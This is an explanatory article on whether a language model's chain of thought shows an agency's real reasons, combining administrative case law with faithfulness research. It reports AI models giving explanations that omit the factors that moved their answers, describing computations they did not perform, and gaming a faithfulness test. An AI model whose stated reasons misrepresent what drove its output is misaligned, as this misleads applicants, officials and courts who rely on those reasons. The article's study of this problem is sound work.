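# Chain-of-thought explanations as evidence of a government agency's actual reasons

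## What is a chain of thought, and why is it taken for the reasons behind a decision?

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a large language model writes before it gives its final answer. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and most of the leading ones now write this text by default. Some government agencies use these models to help with decisions, and the law often requires agencies to explain their decisions. The chain of thought seems to provide the reasons because it comes before the recommendation, is in plain English, and reads like the working that led there. Whether it is evidence of the actual reasons for the decision depends on how the model produces it.

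Take an invented case. A housing office runs applications for a housing benefit through a language model. The model receives the office's rules and the applicant's file, which holds a form, payslips, a tenancy agreement and a caseworker's notes. For one applicant it recommends refusal, and before the recommendation it writes five steps:

1. The applicant rents her home in the district, so the scheme covers her.
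2. Her household is two adults and one child.
3. The scheme sets an income limit for a household of that size.
4. The payslips give the household's yearly income.
5. Income above the limit.

Even if every step is true and the rules require a refusal, the model may not have written "refuse" because of those steps.

### One token at a time

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Repeating this hundreds of times produces a page of output. The model generates a chain of thought in the same way. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a chain can run from several hundred tokens on an easy problem to tens of thousands on a hard one, and all of them count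 toward the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

Each token depends on the tokens before it, so the chain can affect the answer. Once the model has written "income above the limit", it is more likely to write "refuse". Formally, the model samples its recommendation from P(recommendation | file, chain).

The applicant's file is still in the context window when the model reaches the recommendation, though, so her surname, her postcode and the caseworker's notes can all influence the recommendation without passing through the five steps. They can also influence which steps the model writes. And a reader sees only the tokens, not the very large calculation that produces each one. The procedure therefore neither guarantees nor rules out that the decision depends on the chain, and only experiments can settle how much it does.

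### From a prompt to a trained habit

The method began as a way of writing prompts. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, placed eight worked examples before each question. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary prompt gave only the answer, 11, while the new one also spelled out that two cans of three make six and that five plus six is eleven. The next question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 after the ordinary example and 9, the correct answer, after the worked one. On a standard set of school word problems, the method more than doubled the largest models' scores.

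Two of the control experiments by Wei and colleagues show that the position and content of the text affected scores on those problems. When the reasoning came after the answer, scores were about the same as with no reasoning. Replacing the steps with a row of dots did not help either. Wei and colleagues were careful about whether the text also explains the answer. They called the chain an "interpretable window" that suggests how the model "might have arrived" at an answer, and left open what computation lay behind it.

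Worked examples soon turned out to be unnecessary. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, reports that researchers at Google Brain and the University of Tokyo raised scores on mathematical benchmarks by as much as 340% by adding only the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Users no longer had to ask for one. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and the software adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier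 GPT-4o.

OpenAI's announcement did not say what the company had rewarded, but a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek described the rewards for its own model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A first version, R1-Zero, wrote 16 outputs for each question. An output earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. The software then scored each output relative to the other outputs for that question (its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation) and adjusted the model towards those that scored above the group's average. DeepSeek did this "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". Accuracy on a similar exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the chains grew much longer, and the word "wait" began to appear in them as the model went back over earlier steps.

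The chains were also hard to read, and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore added a reward for the share of words in the chain that were in the intended language. This slightly reduced accuracy, but DeepSeek accepted that because people prefer readable text. A later stage of training scored the whole output, including the chain, for harmlessness. OpenAI took a different approach with o1, arguing that a company cannot train the chain to follow its policies or user preferences if it wants to use the chain to monitor the model.

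None of DeepSeek's rewards measured whether the steps describe how the model got its answer. Training of this kind favours chains that lead to more correct answers, but a text can help a calculation without accurately reporting it, as scribbles in a margin can. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the general mistake of reading text that a model learned to produce alongside a process as a report on that process, when nothing in the training justifies that reading.

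### Which text is the reader looking at?

People use "the model's reasoning" for at least three different texts. The first is the raw chain of thought, the sequence of tokens itself. Of these texts, only the raw chain is in the context window when the model writes its answer, so only it can have influenced that answer. Anyone can read it in an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download and run. DeepSeek shows R1's chain in full. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass on the chain of its open-weight model, and notes that the models OpenAI hosts do not offer this.

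With hosted models, the reader sees at best a summary from the provider. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, states that the visible text is never the raw chain. A different model writes the summary, many newer Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it, and the full reasoning comes back only in encrypted form. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and offers an optional summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes its "thought summaries" as condensed versions of the raw text, yet it tells developers they can use them to see how the model "arrived at its conclusion". A housing officer using any of these services would probably see five tidy steps that another process had condensed from a much longer and messier text. The Social Science Research Council post said in 2025 that no tools existed for checking how well such summaries match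 the chains.

An explanation that the model writes after its recommendation cannot have influenced that recommendation. If the officer reads the recommendation and types "Why did you refuse her?", the model generates new text from a context that already contains the refusal. A justification beneath the recommendation in the model's original reply also comes too late to have influenced it.

These texts can differ sharply. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into raw chains. The answers shifted, but the models' later explanations left out the most extreme insertions more than 90% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, acknowledged a planted hint in 93% of its chains and in none of its final replies. DeepSeek-R1 was much more consistent, acknowledging the hint in 95.5% of chains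 and 72.5% of replies. An agency's record of "the model's reasoning" may therefore contain very different things, depending on which product it bought and which text somebody copied.

### Justifying a decision and producing it

A justifying reason counts in favour of a decision whether or not anybody acted on it, while an operative reason is a factor that made a difference to the outcome, whether or not anybody mentions it. Suppose an employer who has disliked a clerk for years catches him stealing and dismisses him, but would have found some excuse to dismiss him anyway. The theft justifies the dismissal, but the operative reason is the employer's dislike. In the housing case, income above the limit justifies the refusal if the rules say so. It was operative if the model would have recommended something else had the income been lower and the rest of the file the same. The same fact can be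 both, and in a well-run office it usually should be.

Computer scientists make a closely related distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. A text that gives reasons is faithful if the stated reasons are the ones that led to the output. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's warning against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer, since the argument would be correct however the model reached that answer.

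The housing file shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Suppose one of the caseworker's notes reads "refused last year". The office deletes that note, changes nothing else, and runs the file again, and the model now recommends granting the benefit. The five steps were then plausible but unfaithful, because the note made the difference and no step mentions it. Now suppose the model had instead written "Refuse, because she was refused last year." Most officers would find this a bad reason, and no rule of the scheme supports it, but it would have been a faithful account of what changed the output. Something like the first case occurs even in simple arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of table lookup on approximate values and then,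 when asked, described carrying digits column by column.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. People who already understood how the model worked would not need the explanation, so those who do need it can judge only whether it is plausible. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, worse than no explanation.

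Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation in words leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful one will probably never exist, so they want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Barez and colleagues give four conditions for faithfulness. The steps must matter, so that reversing one would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the steps. The text must disclose every factor that was critical to the outcome. The reasoning should also be sound by the standards of its field, though they concede that this condition is not strict, since a chain of thought can accurately describe bad reasoning.

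Completeness is the most disputed of these conditions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought in ordinary language is a compressed account, so one that omits an influence may be incomplete rather than false. This is a fair point about minor influences, since a short explanation can't list them all. It is much weaker when the omitted influence changed the result. The refused applicant cannot contest a caseworker's note she never hears about, whether researchers call the explanation incomplete or false.

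### The illusion of transparency

The illusion of transparency, as used here, is a reader's mistaken belief that readable reasoning shows how the model produced its output. Some chains of thought may well show this accurately, but reading one is not enough to establish that it does.

According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), users assume that a chain of thought reveals how the model reached its answer because explicit steps seem transparent. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning, and observes that the text comes "pre-interpreted". A chain is already in sentences, whereas other ways of studying a model start from large arrays of numbers that somebody has to decode. Models also get more answers right when they write out steps, so it is natural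 to credit the improvement to the steps as written.

The companies' vocabulary probably also encourages people to take a chain of thought for the model's reasons. They call the text "thinking", and OpenAI wrote in 2024 that, "Assuming it is faithful and legible", a hidden chain lets it "read the mind" of the model. People can easily leave out that condition when they repeat the claim. Anthropic was blunter in 2025, when it wrote that there is no specific reason why a chain must accurately reflect the true reasoning process. Researchers are tempted too, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) calls it "ever-tempting" to read the steps as a signal of the model's behaviour.

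Psychologists also use the phrase "illusion of transparency", but for a different error. In *The illusion of transparency* (1998), Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec showed that people overestimate how well others can discern their inner states. Liars in their experiments thought their lies were easier to detect than they were, and people who felt disgust thought it showed more than it did. In these cases the person with the inner state is mistaken, whereas with a chain of thought the reader is.

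Barez and colleagues tried to measure how often specialists make the mistake of treating a chain of thought as a true account of the model's computation. They collected 1,000 recent papers that mention chain of thought in the abstract and found that 217 base a central claim on that assumption. A language model, GPT-4o, classified the papers from excerpts, so the figure is rough. Only 13 of the papers dealt with law or finance, and three of those relied on the assumption, which is too few to say much about how lawyers and officials read such text.

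## What does the law want from an agency's stated reasons?

A court that reviews a decision by a US federal agency does not usually decide the matter from scratch. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the court to set the decision aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", breaks the law, or was made without following a required procedure. Otherwise the court may not substitute its own judgment, so its ruling depends heavily on the agency's explanation. The Supreme Court has spent about eighty years working out which explanations count. A chain of thought could satisfy some of these rules easily and others only with difficulty.

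### The grounds the agency gave

The oldest of these rules comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company bought some of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. If those shares had converted like everyone else's, the managers would have held more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. The Commission found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price. It still made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest, reasoning that judge-made rules of equity barred people in their position of trust from trading in this way.

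The Court found that the judge-made rules did no such thing. In court, the Commission also offered a better ground. It argued that its long experience of reorganisations and its knowledge of how much managers control their timing justified a strict rule. The Court accepted that the Commission had broad powers to deal with abuses of this kind, but would not uphold the order on this ground because the Commission had not acted on it. An agency's grounds must be "clearly disclosed and adequately sustained", and a court judges the order on those grounds alone.

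Courts are less strict about the reasons given by legislatures and lower courts. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may affirm a lower court that gave the wrong reasons. The difference is who has authority to decide. In *Chenery*, Congress had entrusted the policy judgment to the Commission, so the judges could not make it for the Commission.

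Justice Hugo Black dissented because he thought the Commission's grounds were already clear enough and the Court was only making it "use more words". He had a point about the outcome, since the Commission later reached the same result with better reasons and the Court upheld it in 1947. But the case established that a court can overturn an agency's decision because of its stated ground, even when the agency could lawfully have reached the same result on another ground.

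### The record and the explanation

The next rule concerns which material a court looks at. The Department of Transportation had approved a six-lane highway through a public park in Memphis, although Congress allowed federal money for such roads only if no "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. The Secretary published no findings. When local citizens sued, the government produced affidavits written for the lawsuit to show that he had made the decision himself and that it was supportable.

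In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, Justice Marshall (1971) called these affidavits post hoc rationalisations, meaning justifications that an agency gives after a decision but did not base the decision on. He sent the case back for review on the administrative record, the material before the Secretary when he decided. The reviewing court had to determine whether the Secretary had weighed the factors that mattered under the statute and whether he had clearly misjudged them.

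Two years later, in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Court took the same approach to a banking regulator that had sent a short letter rejecting an application for a new bank. The reviewing court had to use the existing record, not hold a trial to create a new one. If the letter explained too little, the court could ask the regulator for a fuller account of the reasons it had at the time of the decision.

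*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) deals with the quality of an agency's explanation. A road-safety agency had withdrawn a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It doubted that the automatic belts would help much, but it never properly explained why it was also dropping airbags. The Court required a satisfactory explanation, including "a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made" (quoted in Pasquale, 2025, *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*).

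The five steps in the housing case would do quite well on this test. They set out the facts, the income limit and a conclusion that follows from them, and language models are good at producing this kind of text. A judge can also apply most of the test by reading the text, without knowing who or what wrote it. Pasquale suggests that the test implies thought as well as a rationale, because the agency must "articulate" its explanation. One verb is weak support for that reading, but his broader worry about decisions that nobody has thought through has firmer support in Australian law.

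### New reasons and contrived reasons

In September 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, ended DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had arrived in the United States as children without authorisation. She relied on the Attorney General's advice that the programme was unlawful. After a district court found this explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memorandum defending Duke's decision and adding new reasons, including that DACA encouraged unlawful immigration.

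The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020) is the leading modern case on late reasons. Homeland Security Secretary Nielsen could have elaborated on her predecessor Duke's original reasons for ending DACA, or made a new decision with new reasons, but she could not add new reasons to the old decision nine months later. According to the official summary of the ruling, this restriction promotes accountability to the public, gives people confidence that the reasons are not just convenient positions for litigation, and keeps judicial review orderly. Duke's own explanation also failed, for much the same reason as the agency's in *State Farm*. The legal objection to DACA concerned work permits and other benefits, and she had not explained why it also required ending the protection from deportation.

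Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought it made little sense to exclude a Cabinet Secretary's official explanation, only to send the case back to the same department, which could relabel the memorandum and issue it again. But the legal scholar Eidelson, in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, observes that the administration did not stick to the substance of Nielsen's memorandum after the ruling, and DACA survived. Having to decide again, in public and on the new grounds, was more than a formality. Eidelson was co-counsel for some of the challengers, but these events are a matter of record.

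*Regents* poses a problem for an agency that waits until it is sued to ask its model why it refused somebody. An official who elaborates on her original reasons can draw on her memory of the decision, however imperfect. A model that no longer has the original chain of thought in its context window has to construct a new justification. A court would have good reason to treat that justification as post hoc, even if every sentence in it were correct.

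The rules so far cover the stated grounds and the documents, but do little to establish whether officials acted on those grounds. *United States v. Morgan* (1941) discourages courts from investigating that question. Challengers to an order fixing fees at the Kansas City stockyards had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture under oath about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Court held that he should never have been questioned this way. In *Overton Park*, Marshall restated the rule that courts should usually avoid inquiring into officials' mental processes. Where officials made findings at the time of the decision, the challenger needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour to justify such an inquiry.

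Such evidence came out in the census case. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. His memorandum relied on a request from the Justice Department, which said it wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, and he gave three congressional committees the same explanation. The litigation produced evidence that Ross had wanted the question early on and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

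Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by one group of justices, held that the stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census would have been adequate if it had been true. Joined by a different group, he held that the reason "seems to have been contrived" and that the decision therefore could not stand. SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) gives the vote as 5–4 and summarises the problem as a mismatch between the evidence and the Secretary's explanation. According to the Congressional Research Service's Legal Sidebar (2019), the Justice Department announced five days after the ruling that the census form would not include the question.

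Courts reject an agency's stated reason once someone has shown that it is a pretext (offered to conceal the real reason), but they make pretext very hard to prove. Currey (2024), in *Rationalizing the Administrative Record for Equitable Constitutional Claims*, gives the example of a department that changes its immigration rules and states neutral reasons, while a challenger alleges that it really wants fewer non-white immigrants. The department itself submits the administrative record, which contains only the neutral reasons. If the court looks no further, the challenger has little chance of proving the claim, and lower courts disagree about when they may look further.

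The law seems to presume that officials' stated reasons are their real ones, and lets people rebut the presumption only in unusual cases. Marshall wrote of a "presumption of regularity". This is reasonable for people who hold public office, sign their decisions and risk disgrace if they lie about them. None of this applies to a language model, and DeepSeek's training, for example, did not reward accurate self-reports. A court would need some other basis for extending the presumption to a chain of thought.

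The reasons for *Morgan*'s restraint are also much weaker for a model. Cross-examining a Cabinet Secretary takes up his time and shows little respect for his office, but neither concern applies to running the housing file through the model again without the caseworker's note.

### What are reasons for?

How much it matters whether a stated reason is the real one depends on why the law requires reasons. Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, finds that American courts mostly justify the requirement on practical grounds. Reasons let superiors, legislators and judges supervise officials, and they help private citizens spot mistakes and complain about them.

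His clearest example is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a Supreme Court case about welfare payments. The Court required a decision on a person's eligibility to rest solely on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing. To show that it does, the decision maker should state reasons and indicate the evidence, but need not write a full judicial opinion. The statement of reasons is meant to show that the hearing was not a charade. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court held that the amount of procedure the Constitution requires depends on a balance between the person's interest, the risk of error and the extent to which more procedure would reduce it, and the cost to the government.

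Mashaw thinks these practical answers leave out something more basic. He argues that an official who exercises power over people without giving reasons treats them as objects of administration rather than as citizens who can reason for themselves. He would therefore make the right to reasons fundamental, whether or not giving reasons improves accuracy in a particular programme.

Eidelson adds political accountability to the purposes of the duty to explain. He argues that in *Regents* and the census case, Roberts used that duty to make an administration face the political consequences of its choices. Voters cannot respond properly to a decision if they are wrong about why the government made it. This emphasis was new, since earlier cases had mostly treated explanation as an aid to the courts.

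A false explanation harms some of these purposes more than others. If the only aim is to check that a refusal is lawful, a sound argument may be enough, whatever produced the refusal. A judge can compare the income figure with the payslips and the limit with the rules. If the aim is to catch officials who act on improper grounds, an explanation that played no part in the decision is much worse, because it directs attention to the wrong facts. On Mashaw's more basic view, it also fails the applicant, who can only argue with reasons that didn't decide her case.

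Eidelson argues that an agency's stated reasons must be among its actual reasons, and that the agency must have regarded them as sufficient on their own. An agency that tells the public it acted for some reason implies that the reason was sufficient, so it misleads people if it would have acted differently without other, undisclosed reasons. The dissenters in the census case understood the majority to condemn only a reason that played no part in the decision, a standard Eidelson thinks is too lenient. He does not require an agency to list every consideration, since everyone knows that politics and public relations play some part in government.

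Suppose the applicant's income played some part in the housing case, but the model would have recommended granting the benefit without the note "refused last year". If the office acts as the model did, the refusal would be upheld on the dissenters' reading, because income played some part, but not on Eidelson's. His test comes very close to asking whether the stated reasons include the operative ones. Roberts did not state this test, however, so it is not settled law.

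### Does *Chenery* require a faithful explanation?

Ping applies these rules to language models in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, a blog post for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. She argues that a government AI tool must do at least three things relatively well. Its decisions must fit the evidence, use it accurately and be no more biased than a human official's. Its explanations should be detailed enough that another model or a person could, at least in theory, replicate the result. They must also have "fidelity to the actual reasoning process the model followed".

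The demand about evidence is ordinary administrative law. Requiring replication goes further than the law does for people, since two caseworkers can lawfully reach different decisions on a borderline file. Ping wants replication as a safeguard against invented facts and capricious results. There is a good case for that, because a model may handle thousands of files and nobody can see which ones were close calls. But replication would not establish fidelity, since a model could refuse the same applicant a hundred times because of the caseworker's note and cite her income every time.

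Ping bases her case for fidelity on *Chenery*. She reasons that because agencies generally may not rely on after-the-fact justifications, their models "would ideally" be able to describe the actual steps from input to output.

In *Chenery*, though, nobody doubted that the Commission had relied on the judge-made rules it cited. The Supreme Court objected to a change of ground after the decision. That rule governs when an agency gives its grounds and who gives them, but alone it does not require a true account of what caused the decision. The housing model wrote its five steps before its recommendation, and an officer could sign them as the office's reasons the same day. The steps would then satisfy the rule on timing and authorship even if the caseworker's note had changed the recommendation.

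Other cases give Ping better support. *Overton Park* requires a court to consider whether the decision was based on the relevant factors, which is at least partly about what the decision depended on. The census case requires genuine justifications. Together they support a narrower duty than the one Ping proposes. The agency must really have acted on the grounds it states, but it need not describe every step. No court asks an official to describe what went on in her brain, and there is no obvious reason to demand the equivalent from a model. The applicant mainly needs to know whether her income or the note decided the case.

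Even this narrower duty fits a model imperfectly. Roberts condemned a contrived reason, and contriving a reason takes some intention to mislead. A model may omit the note without anyone intending the omission, and the officer who signs its text may sincerely believe it. It is unclear whether a court would call that pretext. Eidelson's concern about misleading the public applies just as strongly to an innocent mismatch, but his test depends on what the agency regarded as sufficient, and in this example the officer does regard the income as sufficient.

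It also matters whose reasons the text is supposed to give, because the more an agency relies on its model, the more it needs the model's explanations to be faithful. If the officer reads the payslips, checks the limit and would have refused on income alone, then income is the office's actual reason, regardless of what influenced the model. But if she signs whatever appears on the screen, the factors that influenced the model decided the case.

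Ping herself doubts that chain-of-thought prompting can do this. She calls the method "still in its infancy" and worries most that users will put too much trust in explanations that are plausible but have low fidelity.

### Europe, Australia and England

European Union law states the duty more directly. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which Mashaw compares with American law, requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions. The Charter became binding in 2009, after he wrote. Article 41 covers only the EU's own institutions, so a national housing office's duty to give reasons would come mainly from national law.

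The EU's data protection rules also give people a right to information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is much closer to a counterfactual test, in which somebody changes one fact and runs the case again, than to a chain of thought.

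Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, but those are in a different chapter from Article 86.

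Neither Australia nor England has a general common-law duty to give reasons, although statutes in both countries require them for many decisions and English courts also require them where fairness demands it. Australian law is stricter about the thinking behind a decision. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), which Pasquale discusses at length, a minister had to consider representations about land that First Nations women held sacred, and he relied on a summary. The court held that he had to apply his own mind to what the representations said. Staff could help him find the facts and arguments, but he could not simply adopt their assessment.

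A Nevada plan that Pasquale describes might not meet the same requirement. The state's employment department intended to have a Google model draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would review and sign each ruling, and the department expected the work to take five minutes instead of three hours. It is hard to see how a referee could study a transcript and the evidence in that time. Australian law does not apply in Nevada, however, and American courts would focus on the explanation.

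English judges can intervene when an official fetters her discretion, for instance by following a machine's output without exercising her own judgment. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) point out in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that, for the purposes of review, English administrative law treats a decision as a process that begins before anyone decides and extends to the consequences. Problems often start outside the model, in the purpose an agency chose for it or in bad assumptions about its use, and even a perfectly faithful chain of thought would reveal little about them.

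### Five requirements

For machine-written reasons to serve as evidence of an agency's actual reasons, they should meet five requirements. The legal support for them varies.

1. **The agency gave them at the time.** *Chenery*, *Overton Park* and *Regents* settle this for federal agencies. Later text may elaborate on the original reasons but cannot replace them.
2. **They are tied to what produced the decision.** The census case establishes this where an official contrived the reason. It is a reasonable extension, and no more than that so far, where a model's text is wrong and nobody meant to deceive.
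3. **They are complete on the decisive grounds.** An agency may leave out minor influences. Eidelson's test would not let it leave out a factor without which the result would have been different, though the dissenters in the census case read the rule more narrowly.
4. **They are consistent across like cases.** If two applicants differ in no relevant way, the office should be able to explain why it refused one and not the other. Courts regard unexplained inconsistency as a sign of arbitrariness, but they do not demand the exact replication that Ping has in mind.
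5. **A responsible official stands behind them.** Congress gives decisions to agencies, and a model holds no office. Somebody with authority has to adopt the text, which means taking over the machine-written reasons as the agency's own. American law is much less clear than *Tickner* about how much thought that takes.

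## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Only text that comes before a model's answer can have produced that answer. If an agency prompts its model for "yes" or "no" first and an explanation second, the explanation played no part in the result, although a reasoning model may have written a hidden chain of thought before it answered. A chain that comes first may still have had no effect. In the housing case, the applicant's file may have made a refusal almost certain before the model wrote the first of its five steps, in which case the steps did not cause the refusal.

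Researchers can check this by keeping the file the same, changing the written reasoning, and seeing whether the answer changes. The results vary widely across tasks and models.

### Changing the text but not the file

In the most common test, a researcher keeps the first step or two of the reasoning, deletes the rest, and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" so that the model has to answer at once. If the model still answers "refuse", it did not need the deleted steps. If the answer changes to "grant", the model needed something in them, but perhaps only the information. *CRoS* (2026) objects to the test for this reason. Deleting step four of the housing chain, for example, also deletes the yearly income, which the model would then have to work out again from the payslips.

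Developers can also spoil this test by training models to do well on it. In *CRoS*, models rewarded for doing well on the test wrote chains of about 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 for models rewarded only for correct answers, and the short chains often never derived the answer. Models also sometimes keep reasoning after the cut. *Analysis of Spurious CoT Termination* (2026) found that when researchers inserted the marker that ends a chain of thought, models often went on reasoning in the reply, with words like "wait", until they wrote a second end marker. Requiring the model to answer immediately should avoid most of this.

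In a second test, the researcher changes the income in step four to a figure below the limit and lets the model continue. If the model recommends granting the benefit, it used the altered figure. If it still refuses, it may have ignored the text, or it may have detected the error and gone back to the payslips, and only the continuation can show which. Hao and colleagues ran a version of this test on three open-weight models, with 100 responses to each of 50 questions in every condition. Their inserted sentences shifted the models' answers.

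To test whether the exact wording carries information a human reader would miss, researchers can have another model paraphrase the steps without changing their meaning. If accuracy falls, the answers depended partly on the wording. Researchers can also replace the whole chain with dots, as Wei and colleagues did, to see whether the model benefits merely from having more tokens, and so more calculation, before it answers.

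The last test removes or alters a single step. A step can look unnecessary here only because another step repeats it, so Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, test each step twice. They slightly alter the numbers in the step and measure the change in the probability of the original answer, first with the earlier steps intact (N) and then with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too (S). The step's score is

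score = ½ (|N| + |S|)

A score near zero means the model did not need the step, and did not use it when the rest of the text was unreliable. Zhao and colleagues call such a step decorative.

### The housing file, cut after step one

Suppose the office cuts off the chain of thought in the housing case after step one, forces an answer, and finds that the model answers "refuse" 92% of the time. Since that probability cannot exceed 100%, steps two to five together can raise it by at most 8 percentage points.

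According to step one, the applicant rents her home in the district and the scheme covers her. This favours her, so it probably did not make the model more likely to refuse her, and most of the 92% probably came from the file. The office could check this by forcing the model to answer without writing any steps.

A small total change can hide larger changes at individual steps. If step three lowered the chance of refusal to 60% and step four raised it to 96%, both steps mattered, even though the total change was small. To see this, the office would need to force an answer after every step.

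The 92% figure also doesn't show whether income decided the case. The model may have compared the payslips with the limit while computing its first few tokens, in which case steps two to five are an accurate account written afterwards. Or the caseworker's note, "refused last year", may have decided the case, and the income steps are an unintentionally false explanation. The figure would be 92% either way. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful, and that reasoning which changes the answer can still be unfaithful. To find out whether income or the note decided the case, the office has to change the file and run the model again.

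The result also depends on whether the model answers immediately after the cut or first writes new reasoning from that point. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses the second method, with 50 reruns from each step. In one solution to a geometry problem, a sentence in which the model questioned the position of a point raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. A very similar sentence 85 steps earlier had no effect. Under this method, a step that the model would have written anyway scores zero. If every rerun of the housing file includes the income comparison, the comparison scores zero even if the refusal depends on it. So a figure of 92% on reruns means that the result was nearly inevitable, but the remaining text may still have been necessary. The same figure on forced answers would mean that the remaining text was mostly unnecessary.

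### The first experiments

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, introduced several of these tests in 2023. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences.

On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra word problems. In one algebra problem, 30% of an invented people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy, and using dots in place of reasoning did not improve it, so neither information hidden in the wording nor extra calculation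 seemed to explain why reasoning helped.

The questions closest to government work came from China's civil service exam. Reasoning changed the model's answers to these questions more than its answers to any other set except algebra, but accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%. An agency therefore can't tell whether the written reasoning affects the answers by checking whether it improves accuracy.

On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model was more likely than the larger model to change its answer after reasoning. Lanham and colleagues concluded that anyone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. But they tested chatbots prompted to think step by step, and reasoning models now write hundreds of steps without being told to.

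### Writing on after the answer is settled

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. It compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. The first forced the model to answer at that point. The second used a probe, a small program trained to predict the answer from the numbers inside the model. In the third, a separate language model read the text so far and reported whether it pointed to an answer. If the first two methods succeed well before the third, the answer is already settled while the text still reads as undecided.

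On a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe's confidence in one answer stayed at 90% or higher from the first step to the last in 215 of 522 chains from DeepSeek-R1. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

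On graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of the probe of DeepSeek-R1's internal state and that of the reader of its text rose at nearly the same rate over the course of a chain. Boppana and colleagues found a difference between the two rates of 0.012 on these questions, compared with 0.417 on the recall questions. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.227 and 0.435, so a substantial gap remained even on the hard science questions.

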